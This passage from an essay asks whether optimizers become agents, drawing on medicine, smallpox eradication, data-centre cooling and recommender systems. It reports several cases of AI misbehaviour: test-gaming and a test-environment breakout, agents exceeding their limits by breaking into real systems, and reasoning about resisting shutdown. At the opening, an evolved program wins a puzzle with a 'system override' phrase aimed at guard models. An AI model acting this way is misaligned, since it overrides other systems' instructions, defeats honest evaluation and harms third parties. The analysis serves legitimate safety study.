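AlphaEvolve then tried simpler wording, which raised the average to $94. Its later programs tried to override the guards' instructions instead. The best one announced that "a critical system override is now in effect", told the guard to behave as the one who always tells the truth, and asked where the $110 was. This program was only a fixed message with a rule for reading the reply, but it won the full $110 in all 36 arrangements of guards and doors and outscored a logically perfect strategy.

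The arguments for contained optimizers assume that plans rank highest by reaching the goal. But an evaluator ranks programs by score, and where a program can score well without reaching the goal, a short trick can beat any program that works towards it. The researchers caught the triangle exploit because its score was better than the answer they already knew to be right. This check isn't possible for an open problem, where the right answer is unknown. For one problem where programs had to find functions with particular properties, Georgiev and colleagues therefore used a quick evaluator that programs could sometimes exploit and a slower one that used exact arithmetic.

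## Evidence from medicine and from metrics to be maximized

Advocates of the claim often cite two example requests, "cure this disease" and "maximize this metric". Doctors have cured many diseases, and companies spend a great deal of money trying to maximize metrics, so we can examine real solutions to both.

### Cures for a single patient

Hepatitis C is a chronic infection that slowly damages the liver, and for decades doctors had no reliable cure. In 2015 Jordan Feld and colleagues reported a trial of a daily pill that combines sofosbuvir and velpatasvir, which block two different proteins the virus needs to copy itself. A 12-week course cleared the virus in 99 per cent of 624 patients. The molecules in the pill don't compare options, and the treatment is a fixed plan with the same dose every day whatever happens.

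This is a strong counterexample to the claim that the best solution to any hard open-ended problem contains an agent. The problem was hard, the request left the means open, and an agent could have added at most one percentage point. But it is a counterexample only if the request was to cure a patient. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that about 50 million people still had the infection in 2022. Most of them had never been diagnosed, so curing them would require finding them first, which a pill can't do.

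To make CAR-T cells, a laboratory takes T cells, a type of white blood cell, from a cancer patient's blood and adds a gene for a receptor that binds to a protein on the cancer cells, usually CD19 in leukaemia. After the cells return to the patient, each one that meets its target kills it and divides. When the targets run out, most of the CAR-T cells die and a few remain. Michael Kalos and colleagues reported in 2011 that the cells had multiplied more than a thousandfold inside patients. In a 2018 trial by Shannon Maude and colleagues, 81 per cent of 75 children and young adults with relapsed or resistant leukaemia were in remission within three months.

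The amount of treatment therefore depends on the amount of cancer, which no fixed dose could achieve. CAR-T cells are contained optimizers in the sense that a thermostat is. They respond to one signal, and their response reduces it. They don't compare ways of killing cancer, so when some leukaemia cells stop displaying CD19, the CAR-T cells can't switch to another protein. In Maude's trial, most of the relapses that doctors could classify were of this type. The response can also be too strong. About three quarters of the patients developed a dangerous inflammatory reaction, which doctors had to watch for and treat. A CAR-T infusion adapts more than a pill does, but it also needs more attention from people who can adapt in ways the cells can't.

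### Diseases that change

A static cure keeps working only while its target stays the same. Doctors began using the antibiotic methicillin in 1959, and by 1961 British researchers had found staphylococcus bacteria that resisted it.

A treatment for a fast-evolving pathogen doesn't always have to adapt, because its designers can sometimes make resistance very unlikely from the start. Suppose a virus makes 10 billion copies of itself a day in one patient, and each copy has a 1 in 100,000 chance of carrying the mutation that defeats a particular drug. With one drug, about 100,000 resistant copies appear every day. With three drugs that each require a different mutation, a copy must carry all three at once, which would happen about once in 270 years. Doctors treat HIV with combinations for this reason. Single drugs stopped working within months or a few years, while combinations can suppress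 the virus for decades. If a patient takes the drugs irregularly, the virus can acquire the mutations one at a time and the calculation no longer holds. Hepatitis C also mutates rapidly, yet a fixed two-drug pill can cure it.

A fixed treatment works when its designers know which mutations matter. Nobody can list next year's influenza strains in advance, so twice a year WHO's advisers review samples from around the world and recommend strains for the next vaccine. Each vaccine is fixed, but protecting people year after year requires a permanent organization that monitors the virus and chooses which strains to target.

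Tumours are harder still, because they differ between patients and keep changing within each one. One approach is to design a separate treatment for each patient. Jeffrey Weber and colleagues (2024) tested a vaccine in patients who had undergone surgery for melanoma, a skin cancer. A laboratory reads the genes of the patient's tumour, an algorithm selects up to 34 of its mutations, and the vaccine trains the immune system to attack cells that carry them. After 18 months, 79 per cent of patients who received the vaccine with a standard immunotherapy drug were alive without a recurrence, compared with 62 per cent of those who received only the drug. The trial had only 157 patients, and the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Each patient receives a fixed product, but a company that wants to treat every patient needs the whole procedure, including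 the search for which mutations to target.

Another response is to adjust the treatment as the tumour changes. At the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida, Jingsong Zhang and colleagues treated advanced prostate cancer with the drug abiraterone but stopped it whenever a blood marker of the cancer had fallen by half, and restarted it when the marker returned to its original level. They reasoned that continuous treatment kills the sensitive cells and leaves resistant ones without competition. In results published in 2022, the cancer took a median of 33.5 months to progress in 17 patients treated this way, compared with 14.3 months in 16 similar patients who took the drug continuously. The groups were small and not randomized, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The policy adapts by a single if-then rule, without any search.

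### Trials that learn as they go

Much of the search for better treatments happens in clinical trials, and some trials now change while they are running. I-SPY 2, an American trial for women with fast-growing early breast cancer, tests several new drugs at once. Each patient receives standard chemotherapy, usually with one of the new drugs, before surgery. Doctors then check whether any invasive cancer remains.

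The trial sorts tumours into eight types. As results come in, a computer raises the chance that each new patient receives a drug that has been working against her type of tumour. A drug leaves the trial as a success when its estimated chance of succeeding in a later 300-patient trial reaches 85 per cent for at least one group of patients. The researchers drop a drug if that chance falls below 10 per cent for every group.

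John Park and colleagues (2016) compared 115 patients who received the drug neratinib with 78 who did not. Neratinib reached the threshold for one group, women whose tumours had high levels of the protein HER2 and lacked hormone receptors. In that group, an estimated 56 per cent had no remaining invasive cancer with neratinib, compared with 33 per cent without it. After all the results were in, the drug's estimated chance of succeeding in the later trial was 79 per cent.

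The I-SPY 2 trial is an optimizer, since it compares drugs by how well they work and shifts patients towards the better ones. It adapts until it has a good enough answer about which drug to give to which patients, and using that answer takes no further optimizing.

The same is true of drugs that AI systems design. Rentosertib is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to pick the protein to block and to generate candidate molecules. Zuojun Xu and colleagues (2025) tested the drug on 71 patients in China for 12 weeks. The amount of air that patients could breathe out after a full breath rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres in the 17 on a placebo. Because the groups were so small, the ranges of uncertainty overlap, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive.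 The AI system had finished its work before any patient took the drug, which is an ordinary molecule.

### How smallpox ended

Edward Jenner first tested an effective smallpox vaccine in 1796, more than 180 years before the disease disappeared. In 1959 the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, resolved to eradicate smallpox worldwide.

The original strategy against smallpox was close to a fixed plan. WHO assumed that the disease would die out in a country once health workers had successfully vaccinated 80 per cent of its people within four or five years. *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, a chapter of the official history, calls that figure arbitrary and without scientific basis. An expert committee raised the target to 100 per cent in 1964, but according to the chapter, the evidence for the new target was just as poor. Some countries eliminated smallpox this way, but *The Role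 of Research in Viral Disease Eradication and Elimination Programs* describes overall progress between 1959 and 1966 as limited.

WHO began a better-funded programme in January 1967, when smallpox was still endemic in 31 countries or territories. Countries reported 131,776 cases that year, but *Smallpox eradication*, a 1977 paper, estimates the true number at 10 to 15 million. WHO still aimed to vaccinate 80 per cent of each population, but it also asked every health unit to report its cases weekly.

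The change of strategy began in early 1967, when the American doctor William Foege found a smallpox epidemic in eastern Nigeria before his vaccine shipments had arrived. According to Lane (2006), in *Mass Vaccination and Surveillance/Containment in the Eradication of Smallpox*, Foege asked medical missionaries to give the little vaccine they had to people who had been in close contact with patients, and the outbreak quickly ended. His team then ran a textbook mass vaccination campaign in the city of Abakaliki. An independent survey found that the campaign had effectively vaccinated 88 per cent of the people, yet 33 cases of smallpox soon followed.

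In late 1967, eastern Nigeria switched to finding and containing smallpox outbreaks. It stopped transmission within five months, after vaccinating 750,000 of its 12 million people. Vaccinating 80 per cent of the population would have taken 9.6 million vaccinations, nearly 13 times as many. Mali cleared the disease with only 51 per cent of its population vaccinated. In Central Java, a 1969 survey found that more than 95 per cent of 23 million people were vaccinated, but the region had over 1,700 cases that year, nearly all among people the vaccinators had missed (*Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* gives the figures).

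The new strategy, often called ring vaccination, worked because of how smallpox spread. Patients became infectious only around the time the rash appeared, and they usually infected people who had spent a long time close to them, rarely more than three. Vaccination within about three days of exposure could still prevent the disease. Cases also formed chains, with two weeks between one case and the next. A chain therefore produced at least 25 to 50 cases a year, so a country with 500 cases a year had at most 10 to 20 chains to find. The same method would have done badly against measles, because one case in West Africa often led to six or more and nearly every child caught the disease.

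Eradication is like the machine that needs all 100 parts to work, because a chain of transmission that survives anywhere can restart an epidemic. Mass vaccination spreads effort over everybody, including millions of people who will never be exposed to the virus, and still leaves gaps, whereas containment directs the effort to wherever the virus is.

| Year | Cases reported worldwide | What happened |
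|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 131,776 | The intensified programme begins |
| 1968 | 79,951 | Western and central Africa switch to containment |
| 1969 | 54,199 | Indonesia and Afghanistan switch |
| 1970 | 33,693 | Western and central Africa record their last cases |
| 1971 | 52,807 | Brazil records its last cases, and Ethiopia's new programme finds 26,329 |
| 1972 | 65,140 | Indonesia clears the disease, and returning refugees carry it back into Bangladesh |
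| 1973 | 135,904 | India begins searching village by village |

Part of the increase after 1970 came from better searching. Ethiopia had reported only 722 cases in 1970, before its programme began. Like a program that exploits its evaluator, an official whose only aim was to reduce the reported figure could have done so by not searching for cases. Something like this happened in India, where supervisors treated cases as proof of a poor vaccination campaign and health units suppressed their reports.

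Simple containment was not enough in the most crowded parts of Asia. From October 1973, India sent health workers to every village in the affected states to show people a picture of a smallpox patient and ask whether they had seen anyone similar. More than 120,000 workers took part in each national search. Supervisors reported that the first search had covered 90 per cent of villages, but surveillance teams found that it had covered fewer than half. After each later search, independent teams visited a sample of places, and workers searched again wherever coverage was below 85 per cent. The organizers later raised the standard to 90 per cent and deliberately checked the places most likely to have been missed.

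The work around each patient also became stricter. The programme hired guards to stay at the patient's house day and night, and workers listed and vaccinated everyone within five kilometres, as the medical article *Smallpox* describes. Known outbreaks in Asia fell from 8,086 in June 1974 to 517 by the end of the year. Then floods and famine in Bangladesh displaced hundreds of thousands of people, and outbreaks there rose from 78 in October 1974 to 1,280 in May 1975. Emergency funds paid for more staff, and Bangladesh had its last case on 16 October 1975. The world's last naturally occurring case was in Somalia on 26 October 1977. An international commission certified eradication in December 1979, and the World Health Assembly declared it on 8 May 1980.

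The change of strategy does not account for all of this, because the programme also had more money, freeze-dried vaccine that survived heat, and a new two-pronged needle that needed very little vaccine. According to the chapter, mass vaccination alone eliminated smallpox, or would have done, in South America and most African countries, though not in Bangladesh, India, Indonesia or Pakistan. A fixed plan was therefore good enough in many places. The closest to a controlled comparison was in West Java, where one district used containment alone, another combined it with mass vaccination and a third began with mass vaccination. Lane reports that the outcome convinced Indonesian officials that containment was better, but gives no figures.

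The programme did not always adapt well, either. From 1969, WHO headquarters recommended giving priority to containment, but India and Pakistan did not adopt it nationally until 1973. By 1977, some advisers in Somalia were so attached to containment that they treated a once adaptive strategy as a fixed plan and opposed mass vaccination in any area, whatever the need.

### Keeping a data centre cool

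The smallpox campaign could end once it had succeeded. Countries stopped routine vaccination, and the workers who had searched for cases went back to other jobs. The task of keeping a data centre cool with as little energy as possible is never finished, because the weather and the computers' workload keep changing.

Google's engineers began applying machine learning to data centre cooling in about 2014. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, explain why ordinary rules did poorly. Pumps, chillers and cooling towers affect one another in complicated ways, nobody can write a rule for every combination of conditions, and each building is different. The engineers trained one group of neural networks on past sensor readings to predict a building's energy efficiency, and two more to predict temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system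 would not recommend anything unsafe.

In a live test, the system cut the energy used for cooling by 40 per cent. The data centre's overhead, which includes cooling and all other energy not used by its computers, fell by 15 per cent. If a building uses 1.12 units of energy for every unit that reaches its computers, the overhead is 0.12, and a 15 per cent cut in overhead would reduce the total to about 1.10.

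At this stage the program made recommendations and the staff carried them out. The staff told the developers that this took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether the system could save as much energy without them. By 2018 it was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how the system works. Every five minutes, it takes readings from thousands of sensors, predicts the effects of different combinations of actions, discards those with too uncertain a prediction, and picks the one that is predicted to use the least energy within the safety limits. A separate control system in the building checks the instructions before carrying them out. Staff can switch the AI off at any time, and the building then returns to its ordinary rules.

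| Stage | Who carried out the actions | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Staff, on the program's recommendations | 40 per cent of cooling energy in a live test |
| 2017, at the launch of direct control | The program | 12 per cent less energy per unit of cooling than before AI control |
| 2018, about nine months after the launch | The program | About 30 per cent, on the same measure |

The table doesn't show that direct control saved less than recommendations did, because the 2016 test compared periods with the system on and off, while the two later figures compare performance with past records. The developers had also restricted the direct-control system to a narrower range of settings for safety. The increase from 12 to 30 per cent is more informative, because the measure stayed the same while the system's training data grew about sevenfold.

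The cooling system does a real search at run time, and its history closely fits Gwern's reasons for expecting agents to replace tools. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, and people found it tiresome to carry out the program's advice. However, its savings were measured against the buildings' existing rules. Google's scheduling formula shows that a better rule can sometimes perform very well, and the staff learned from the program's recommendations that spreading the cooling load over more equipment worked best. People can write that down as a rule, so some of the savings may not need a search.

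Later systems have had smaller gains. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports savings of about 9 and 13 per cent in live experiments at two outside sites, run with the equipment company Trane. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) lists a system for cooling telecoms equipment that the Canadian telecoms company TELUS and the Vector Institute built and trained on a simulated copy of a building.

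### Keeping people watching

YouTube's recommender chooses from millions of videos for users with different histories. Its earlier models mostly learned to predict what a user would click on or watch next. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a move to reinforcement learning, in which the model learns to choose videos that maximize reward over the following 4 to 10 hours. The reward reflects clicks, watch time and other activity.

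The main difficulty was that the training data came from earlier versions of the recommender. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with ten items worth 1 to 10 points, where the old system showed the worst item most often and the best one least often. A policy trained on this record without any correction picks each item in proportion to its value multiplied by how often the old system showed it, so it picks the best item 4.5 per cent of the time, as often as the worst. If training gives more weight to choices that the old system rarely made, the policy learns to pick the best item every time.

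The researchers tested three changes in turn on live users:

| Change | Effect on watch time | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Training on some randomly varied recommendations | +0.07 per cent | None reported |
| Correcting for what earlier versions had shown | No significant change | 0.53 per cent more videos viewed |
| Adjusting the correction for showing several videos at once | +0.85 per cent | 0.16 per cent fewer videos viewed |

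Each test compared a new version with the previous one, which already used reinforcement learning, so none of these figures measures the gain from moving from click prediction to reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also points out that the tests didn't isolate any benefit from accounting for how today's recommendations affect later behaviour. The results are good evidence that correcting for old data helps, but they provide little evidence about whether planning ahead does.

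The delivered model doesn't plan ahead at run time either. It turns the user's history into a list of numbers, looks up the videos whose numbers match best, and passes some of them to a separate model that ranks them alongside suggestions from other sources. The optimizing for results over several hours happens in training, which continued during the tests as the model learned from new events with a delay of less than a day. Each version of the model is close to a stored answer, and the optimizer is the training process that keeps replacing it.

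Both parts have continued to develop. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) extends the method to whole sessions and corrects for several steps. Chen and colleagues had corrected only for the current choice because correcting for later ones made training unstable. Other companies now use models that generate recommendations directly, and they train the whole system on reward signals, as *SSRLive* (2026) describes. YouTube's ranking model now uses "semantic IDs", codes that similar videos share, so it can judge a new video before anyone has watched it. *IDs That Mean Something* (2026) uses this as a case study. TechSpot's *As Google doubles down on AI spending, Gemini delivers a breakout quarter* reports that YouTube also uses Google's Gemini models to refine its recommendations.

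People changed the objective too. In 2019, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, YouTube said it was altering its recommendations to reduce the spread of misinformation and conspiracy theories. Training on watch time would not have led to that decision, because someone outside the system had to decide that watch time was the wrong thing to maximize on its own.

### Where the solution ends

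Open-ended requests therefore differ in whether they can be finished. Curing a patient of hepatitis C or eradicating smallpox may take an enormous adaptive effort, but the optimizing can stop once the target is reached. Keeping energy use low or watch time high requires continued adjustment as conditions change. A simple rule like the boat's controller can make those adjustments, and if conditions didn't change, even a static solution such as better insulation could keep energy use low.

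A request that sounds like a fixed target can also turn out to be a metric to keep improving. The work of protecting people from smallpox ended when the disease was eradicated, but the work of protecting them from influenza has no end in sight, even though vaccines are the main answer to both.

Whether a solution includes the part that adjusts depends on where we draw the solution's boundary. The answer to "get rid of smallpox" could be a vaccine, which is static, or a campaign that employed over 100,000 people in India alone to search, compare and redirect effort. Google's cooling system shows how easily the boundary moves. In 2016 staff carried out the system's recommendations, and by 2018 the system controlled the cooling directly. Both versions used neural networks to predict the effects of possible actions, but only the second could act on those predictions without staff.

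It makes most sense to count as part of a solution only what the asker doesn't already have. A doctor who asks for a cure can already diagnose patients, adjust doses, notice resistance and change drugs, so a molecule is a complete answer. A government without a working health service needs more. India, Pakistan and Bangladesh could use existing health workers for their smallpox searches, but Ethiopia and Somalia had too few, so the programme there hired temporary workers, some of them illiterate, who knew the land and its people. The vaccine was the same everywhere, but the solution had to include more searchers in countries that had fewer to begin with.

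Static solutions can look more self-sufficient than they are, because the people who adapt them aren't counted as part of the solution. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* describes what happens when nobody adapts them. Smallpox vaccinators under pressure to reach high totals vaccinated the same schoolchildren repeatedly, while many other people remained unprotected. Decades later, a study of malaria prevention in Africa found that many new bed nets had gone to households that already had enough.

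## Whether an optimizer inside a solution is an agent

Google's cooling system predicts energy use and temperatures but not what the staff will do, so it can't plan to stop them from switching it off. Arguments about AI risk concern optimizers that could make such plans. Some writers expect any optimizer that can handle hard enough problems to be able to make them, while others think a very strong optimizer can stay as limited as the cooling system.

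### Why long tasks might require wanting

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) that being an optimizer and being an agent go together. He says that a system wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. This definition leaves open whether the system feels anything. In an example he borrows from Yudkowsky, nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

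Long tasks, such as large engineering projects, keep running into surprises because nobody can observe the world fully. To succeed, a system has to notice each problem, find a way round it and return to the same target. Soares concludes that a system that succeeds at long tasks will behave as if it wants something, and he calls this almost a tautology.

Small differences in persistence matter a lot when a project has many obstacles. Suppose a project meets 100 obstacles, any of which can end it. A system that gets past each obstacle 99 per cent of the time will finish about 37 per cent of such projects. At 99.9 per cent, it will finish about 90 per cent.

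Soares adds, with less argument, that the system's target may not be the one its developers trained it on. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people came to want good meals, warmth and admiration, and invented birth control. If a system has the wrong target, a person who tries to shut it down is another obstacle to reaching that target.

Soares thinks that using the system only as an adviser doesn't avoid the problem. A complete plan for a long series of experiments, like one for a chess game, would be far too large to write out, and some results might change how scientists understand the subject. He therefore expects any useful advice to involve a reasoner that keeps working while the experiments go on.

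Yudkowsky and Soares restated the argument in 2025, in the online supplement to their book. *Resources for Chapter 3* defines wanting in much the same way, and *The Road to Wanting* describes it as a matter of degree. A thermostat steers, but if its thermometer sticks at 67°F it will run the heater forever. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre reported in 1915 that a digger wasp always inspected her burrow before dragging a cricket inside. When he moved the cricket away during the inspection, she dragged it back and inspected again, 40 times in a row. In another colony, a wasp dragged the cricket straight in after two or three repetitions. Yudkowsky and Soares speculate that a beaver can go further and choose different twigs after the first ones break.

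Each of these animals can handle more kinds of obstacle than the one before. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that evolution kept producing animals that want things because even a little planning helps. They compare a driver who has memorized a list of turns with one who has learned the street map and can find a route between any two points.

Animals, however, have to find food, shelter and mates in an open world, while a program may have a single job. Drexler makes a similar objection in *The Resource Frame* (2025). He argues that people expect AI to pursue its own goals because evolution shaped the intelligence they know, whereas different pressures shape AI. He prefers to think of AI as a pool of abilities for people to direct. His argument is good for narrow services but weaker for a system trained on thousands of different long tasks, because such training exerts a pressure more like evolution's.

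### Optimizers that rate only their own output

In *The Problem*, MIRI calls solving long-horizon problems "essentially the same thing" as goal-oriented behaviour, and gives the chess engine Stockfish as an example. Stockfish keeps playing to win whatever its opponent does, and it changes its plan at once when a move blocks it.

But Stockfish steers only the game in its model. Although a chess program can make excellent long plans, it does nothing if someone flips the board over or refuses to move its pieces, as a commenter on Soares's essay pointed out.

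Participants in another online discussion call this "limited optimization", a term that also fits Skalse's linear-program solver. One of their examples is a teacher drawing up a class schedule. A timetable program might score each timetable by its clashes and gaps, without counting effects on the school such as the head teacher resigning. An agent instead rates the consequences of its actions in a world that includes the agent itself.

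Agents need limited optimization too. If an agent weighed every consequence of each thought, it would also have to weigh the consequences of that weighing, and it would never finish. It has to answer some questions with narrow searches, so finding such a search inside a system is not evidence for or against the whole system being an agent.

A theorem prover is a clear case of limited optimization. It searches for a chain of steps that a proof checker will accept, and it may return to the same theorem after thousands of dead ends. It is quite persistent, but all its obstacles are mathematical. Soares's argument doesn't cover it, because the rules of a proof are fully known and never change.

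A trading program's profit depends on what other traders do. Suppose it must buy 100,000 shares. If it ignores its effect on the market and buys them all at once, it might push the price up steadily by 20p, which would cost an extra £10,000. A better program predicts how its orders will move the price and spreads them over the day. That program is an agent because it chooses actions using a model of their effects. It might even learn to mislead other traders by placing orders and then cancelling them, without having any concept of a trader. But if placing and cancelling orders are its only actions, it can't lobby a regulator or move itself to another computer, even if that would be profitable.

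For a software agent told to fix a bug, much depends on its tools. A program that proposes a correction for an engineer to read can be a limited optimizer. Many software agents can also run commands and change files, and they count as successful when the tests pass. An agent can make the tests pass by correcting the code, but it can also take a shortcut by returning the expected answers in the tested cases or editing the tests. According to the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes took both shortcuts, and OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to repair a broken test.

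The corrected code is still a static solution, and the agent is no longer needed once the code is finished. A company that asks for software that stays free of bugs is more likely to need the agent itself.

### Where the goal is

Paul Christiano objected that Soares's definition of wanting is too weak for arguments about AI risk. A language model will suggest ways around the obstacles to whatever goal a user gives it. If a program carried out those suggestions, the model would count as wanting that goal. But the user can change the goal by changing the prompt, whereas the risk arguments depend on people being unable to control what the system wants.

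Another participant compared the model to a calculator, a tool inside a larger system that maximizes something and is not itself a tool. Likewise, a language model might have no lasting goal of its own while the loop that keeps prompting it does. Drexler takes a similar view of current products in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, writing that "agentic" workflows organize work on tasks rather than autonomous pursuit of goals.

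If the asker receives the loop, the solution contains an agent, whichever part holds the goal. Christiano's objection matters more for how dangerous that agent is. An engineer can read and correct a goal in a prompt more easily than one that training has left in the model.

Another proposal was to avoid rewarding long-term results. A person could rate each hour of an AI system's work by how much it seemed to help with a six-month objective, and the system might then complete the project while aiming only at good hourly ratings. The commenter who suggested this accepted that such a system might perform worse than one trained on final results. A sceptic about similar arrangements in companies replied that employees work towards long-term goals because they want to satisfy their bosses, who want to satisfy theirs. In the hourly scheme, the person giving the ratings would supply the long-term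 goal.

In *Computers Don't Want*, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2025) rejects talk of wanting. He argues that a computer follows instructions, and that if AI seems to pursue goals, that is a property of its training and not evidence of independent agency. This doesn't answer Soares, whose definition concerns only what a system does, such as getting round obstacles, whatever role training played in producing that behavior.

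### Nobody agrees on how to measure it

One critic asked Soares for predictions that could prove him wrong, and offered some. The critic gave a 70 per cent chance that by December 2025 AI could write novels that judges would prefer to a random bookshop novel at least half the time. If that happened, the critic gave an 85 per cent chance that an AI about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. Someone replied that the disagreement was almost entirely about what "tool-like" means. The critic answered that a bet doesn't need a formal definition, and that they could ask several AI researchers to rate how much a system seemed to want things.

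MacDermott and colleagues count a system as directed at a goal to the extent that you could predict its behaviour by assuming it optimizes for that goal. By this definition, a mouse that heads straight for the cheese in a maze is more strongly directed at reaching the cheese than one that wanders at random.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, point out that several goals can fit the same path. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might be after that piece, any cheese or just a full stomach. The paper concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That seems too strong, since swapping the cheese for bread would rule out some of these goals. But the answer still depends on which goals the researcher thinks to test.

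Limited ability also makes it hard to infer a system's goals from its behaviour. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a language model move through a grid to a target square. When it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When they removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. It is hard to say whether this reflects a second goal or a habit from puzzles in which keys matter. The model also made more mistakes on larger and more cluttered grids, which more likely reflects limited skill than a weaker goal. Arghal and colleagues therefore also examined the network's internal activity and found a rough map of the model's position and the target.

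### Coherence theorems

Some writers argue from mathematics that capable systems must have goals. They cite "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that a system can end up worse off by its own standards, for no gain, unless it acts as if it maximizes expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability). They conclude that a very capable system would be a utility maximizer because it would avoid such losses.

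In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley checked the theorems that people cite and found that none of them proves this. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that a system can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions. The theorem doesn't mention losses. One of the four conditions is completeness, which requires the system to prefer one of any two options or to be exactly indifferent between them.

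Thornley's example of incomplete preferences is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If you were exactly indifferent between them, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer the egg. For many people it wouldn't, so they have a gap in their preferences.

Without a further rule, a trader could exploit this gap. Suppose you turn down the egg and a dollar in favor of the album, then swap the album for the egg alone. Neither choice goes against your preferences, yet you end up a dollar worse off than you could have been. Thornley's solution is never to choose anything worse than an option you have already turned down, so you would keep the album. If you know in advance which trades are coming, this rule never makes you act against a preference, so avoiding losses doesn't require complete preferences.

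One critic replied that Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem is too strict. On Yudkowsky's looser definition, such a theorem shows only that a system that avoids a certain kind of self-defeating behaviour is consistent in a certain way.

Neither definition settles whether a capable system must pursue goals in the world, because consistent preferences can be about anything. The timetable program can have consistent preferences about timetables and none about the school. The Alignment Forum's *Coherence Arguments* page lists essays on both sides. In two of them, Rohin Shah argues that coherence doesn't entail goal-directed behaviour, and Katja Grace argues that coherence still creates a force towards such behaviour.

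### What agents have done so far

If long tasks require an AI system to pursue a goal steadily, you might expect it to fail at them by steadily pursuing the wrong one. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) tested this by dividing errors into bias, which is consistent, and variance, which is not. Suppose a program should order 100 boxes. If it always orders 110, its average squared error is 100, all of it bias. If it orders 90 half the time and 110 the other half, its average squared error is also 100, but all of it is variance.

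Researchers gave several models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini, the same questions and coding tasks at least 30 times each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This was partly because the tasks that took longer were harder, but it also held between longer and shorter attempts at the same task, which did about equally well.

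This is good evidence that the models' failures don't come from a hidden, consistent goal. It is weaker evidence against Soares, whose argument is about systems that succeed. A model whose mistakes are random could still pursue its goal consistently when it succeeds.

In 2026, some agents pursued assigned goals much too persistently. In September, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had to retrieve hidden data from a simulated target, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Along the way, it looked for money to buy a phone number it needed to register an email address.

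Anthropic concluded that the models had recklessly pursued their assigned tasks and interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing. It found no sign that they had goals beyond those tasks or had tried to evade oversight.

The search for money and an email address, in a task that was about neither, is an example of instrumental convergence, and the persistence is what Soares predicted. But the goals came from the instructions, as they would on Christiano's account. So a narrow goal that someone else assigned can be enough to lead an agent to harm strangers.

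The behaviour also varied between models and between runs. One of the four models, an internal research model, stopped its attack when it recognized that the systems were real, although Anthropic thinks this may have been luck. In separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which deliberately allowed internet access, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

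### From a timetable to an agent

Four features make a contained optimizer more like an agent, and changes to the timetable program can illustrate each of them. One is the breadth of its objective. If the school scores the program by clashes and gaps, only the timetable affects the score, but if it scores the program by the summer's exam results, anything that affects those results becomes relevant, including which pupils take the exams.

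Another is a model of the world that includes people. A program that can model teachers' reactions might predict that they will accept worse hours if the changes come gradually. It might also predict that the head teacher will cancel the program after a bad week, in which case plans that prevent the cancellation could score higher.

These two features have limited effects if the program can only print a timetable, so freedom to choose the means also matters. With a budget and an email account, the program could hire tutors, or persuade weaker pupils to drop a subject. Hard research seems to require this kind of freedom. According to *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, people have to specify such tasks by their outcomes, and an AI system then has to cope with obstacles nobody foresaw.

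The last is the lack of a stopping point. A program that delivers one timetable in August gains nothing from extra funds in October, but one that runs indefinitely benefits from anything that helps it later, including staying switched on. The surrounding software, rather than the model, can also lack a stopping point. In one of Anthropic's four incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organizations' systems after it was unable to abort its task.
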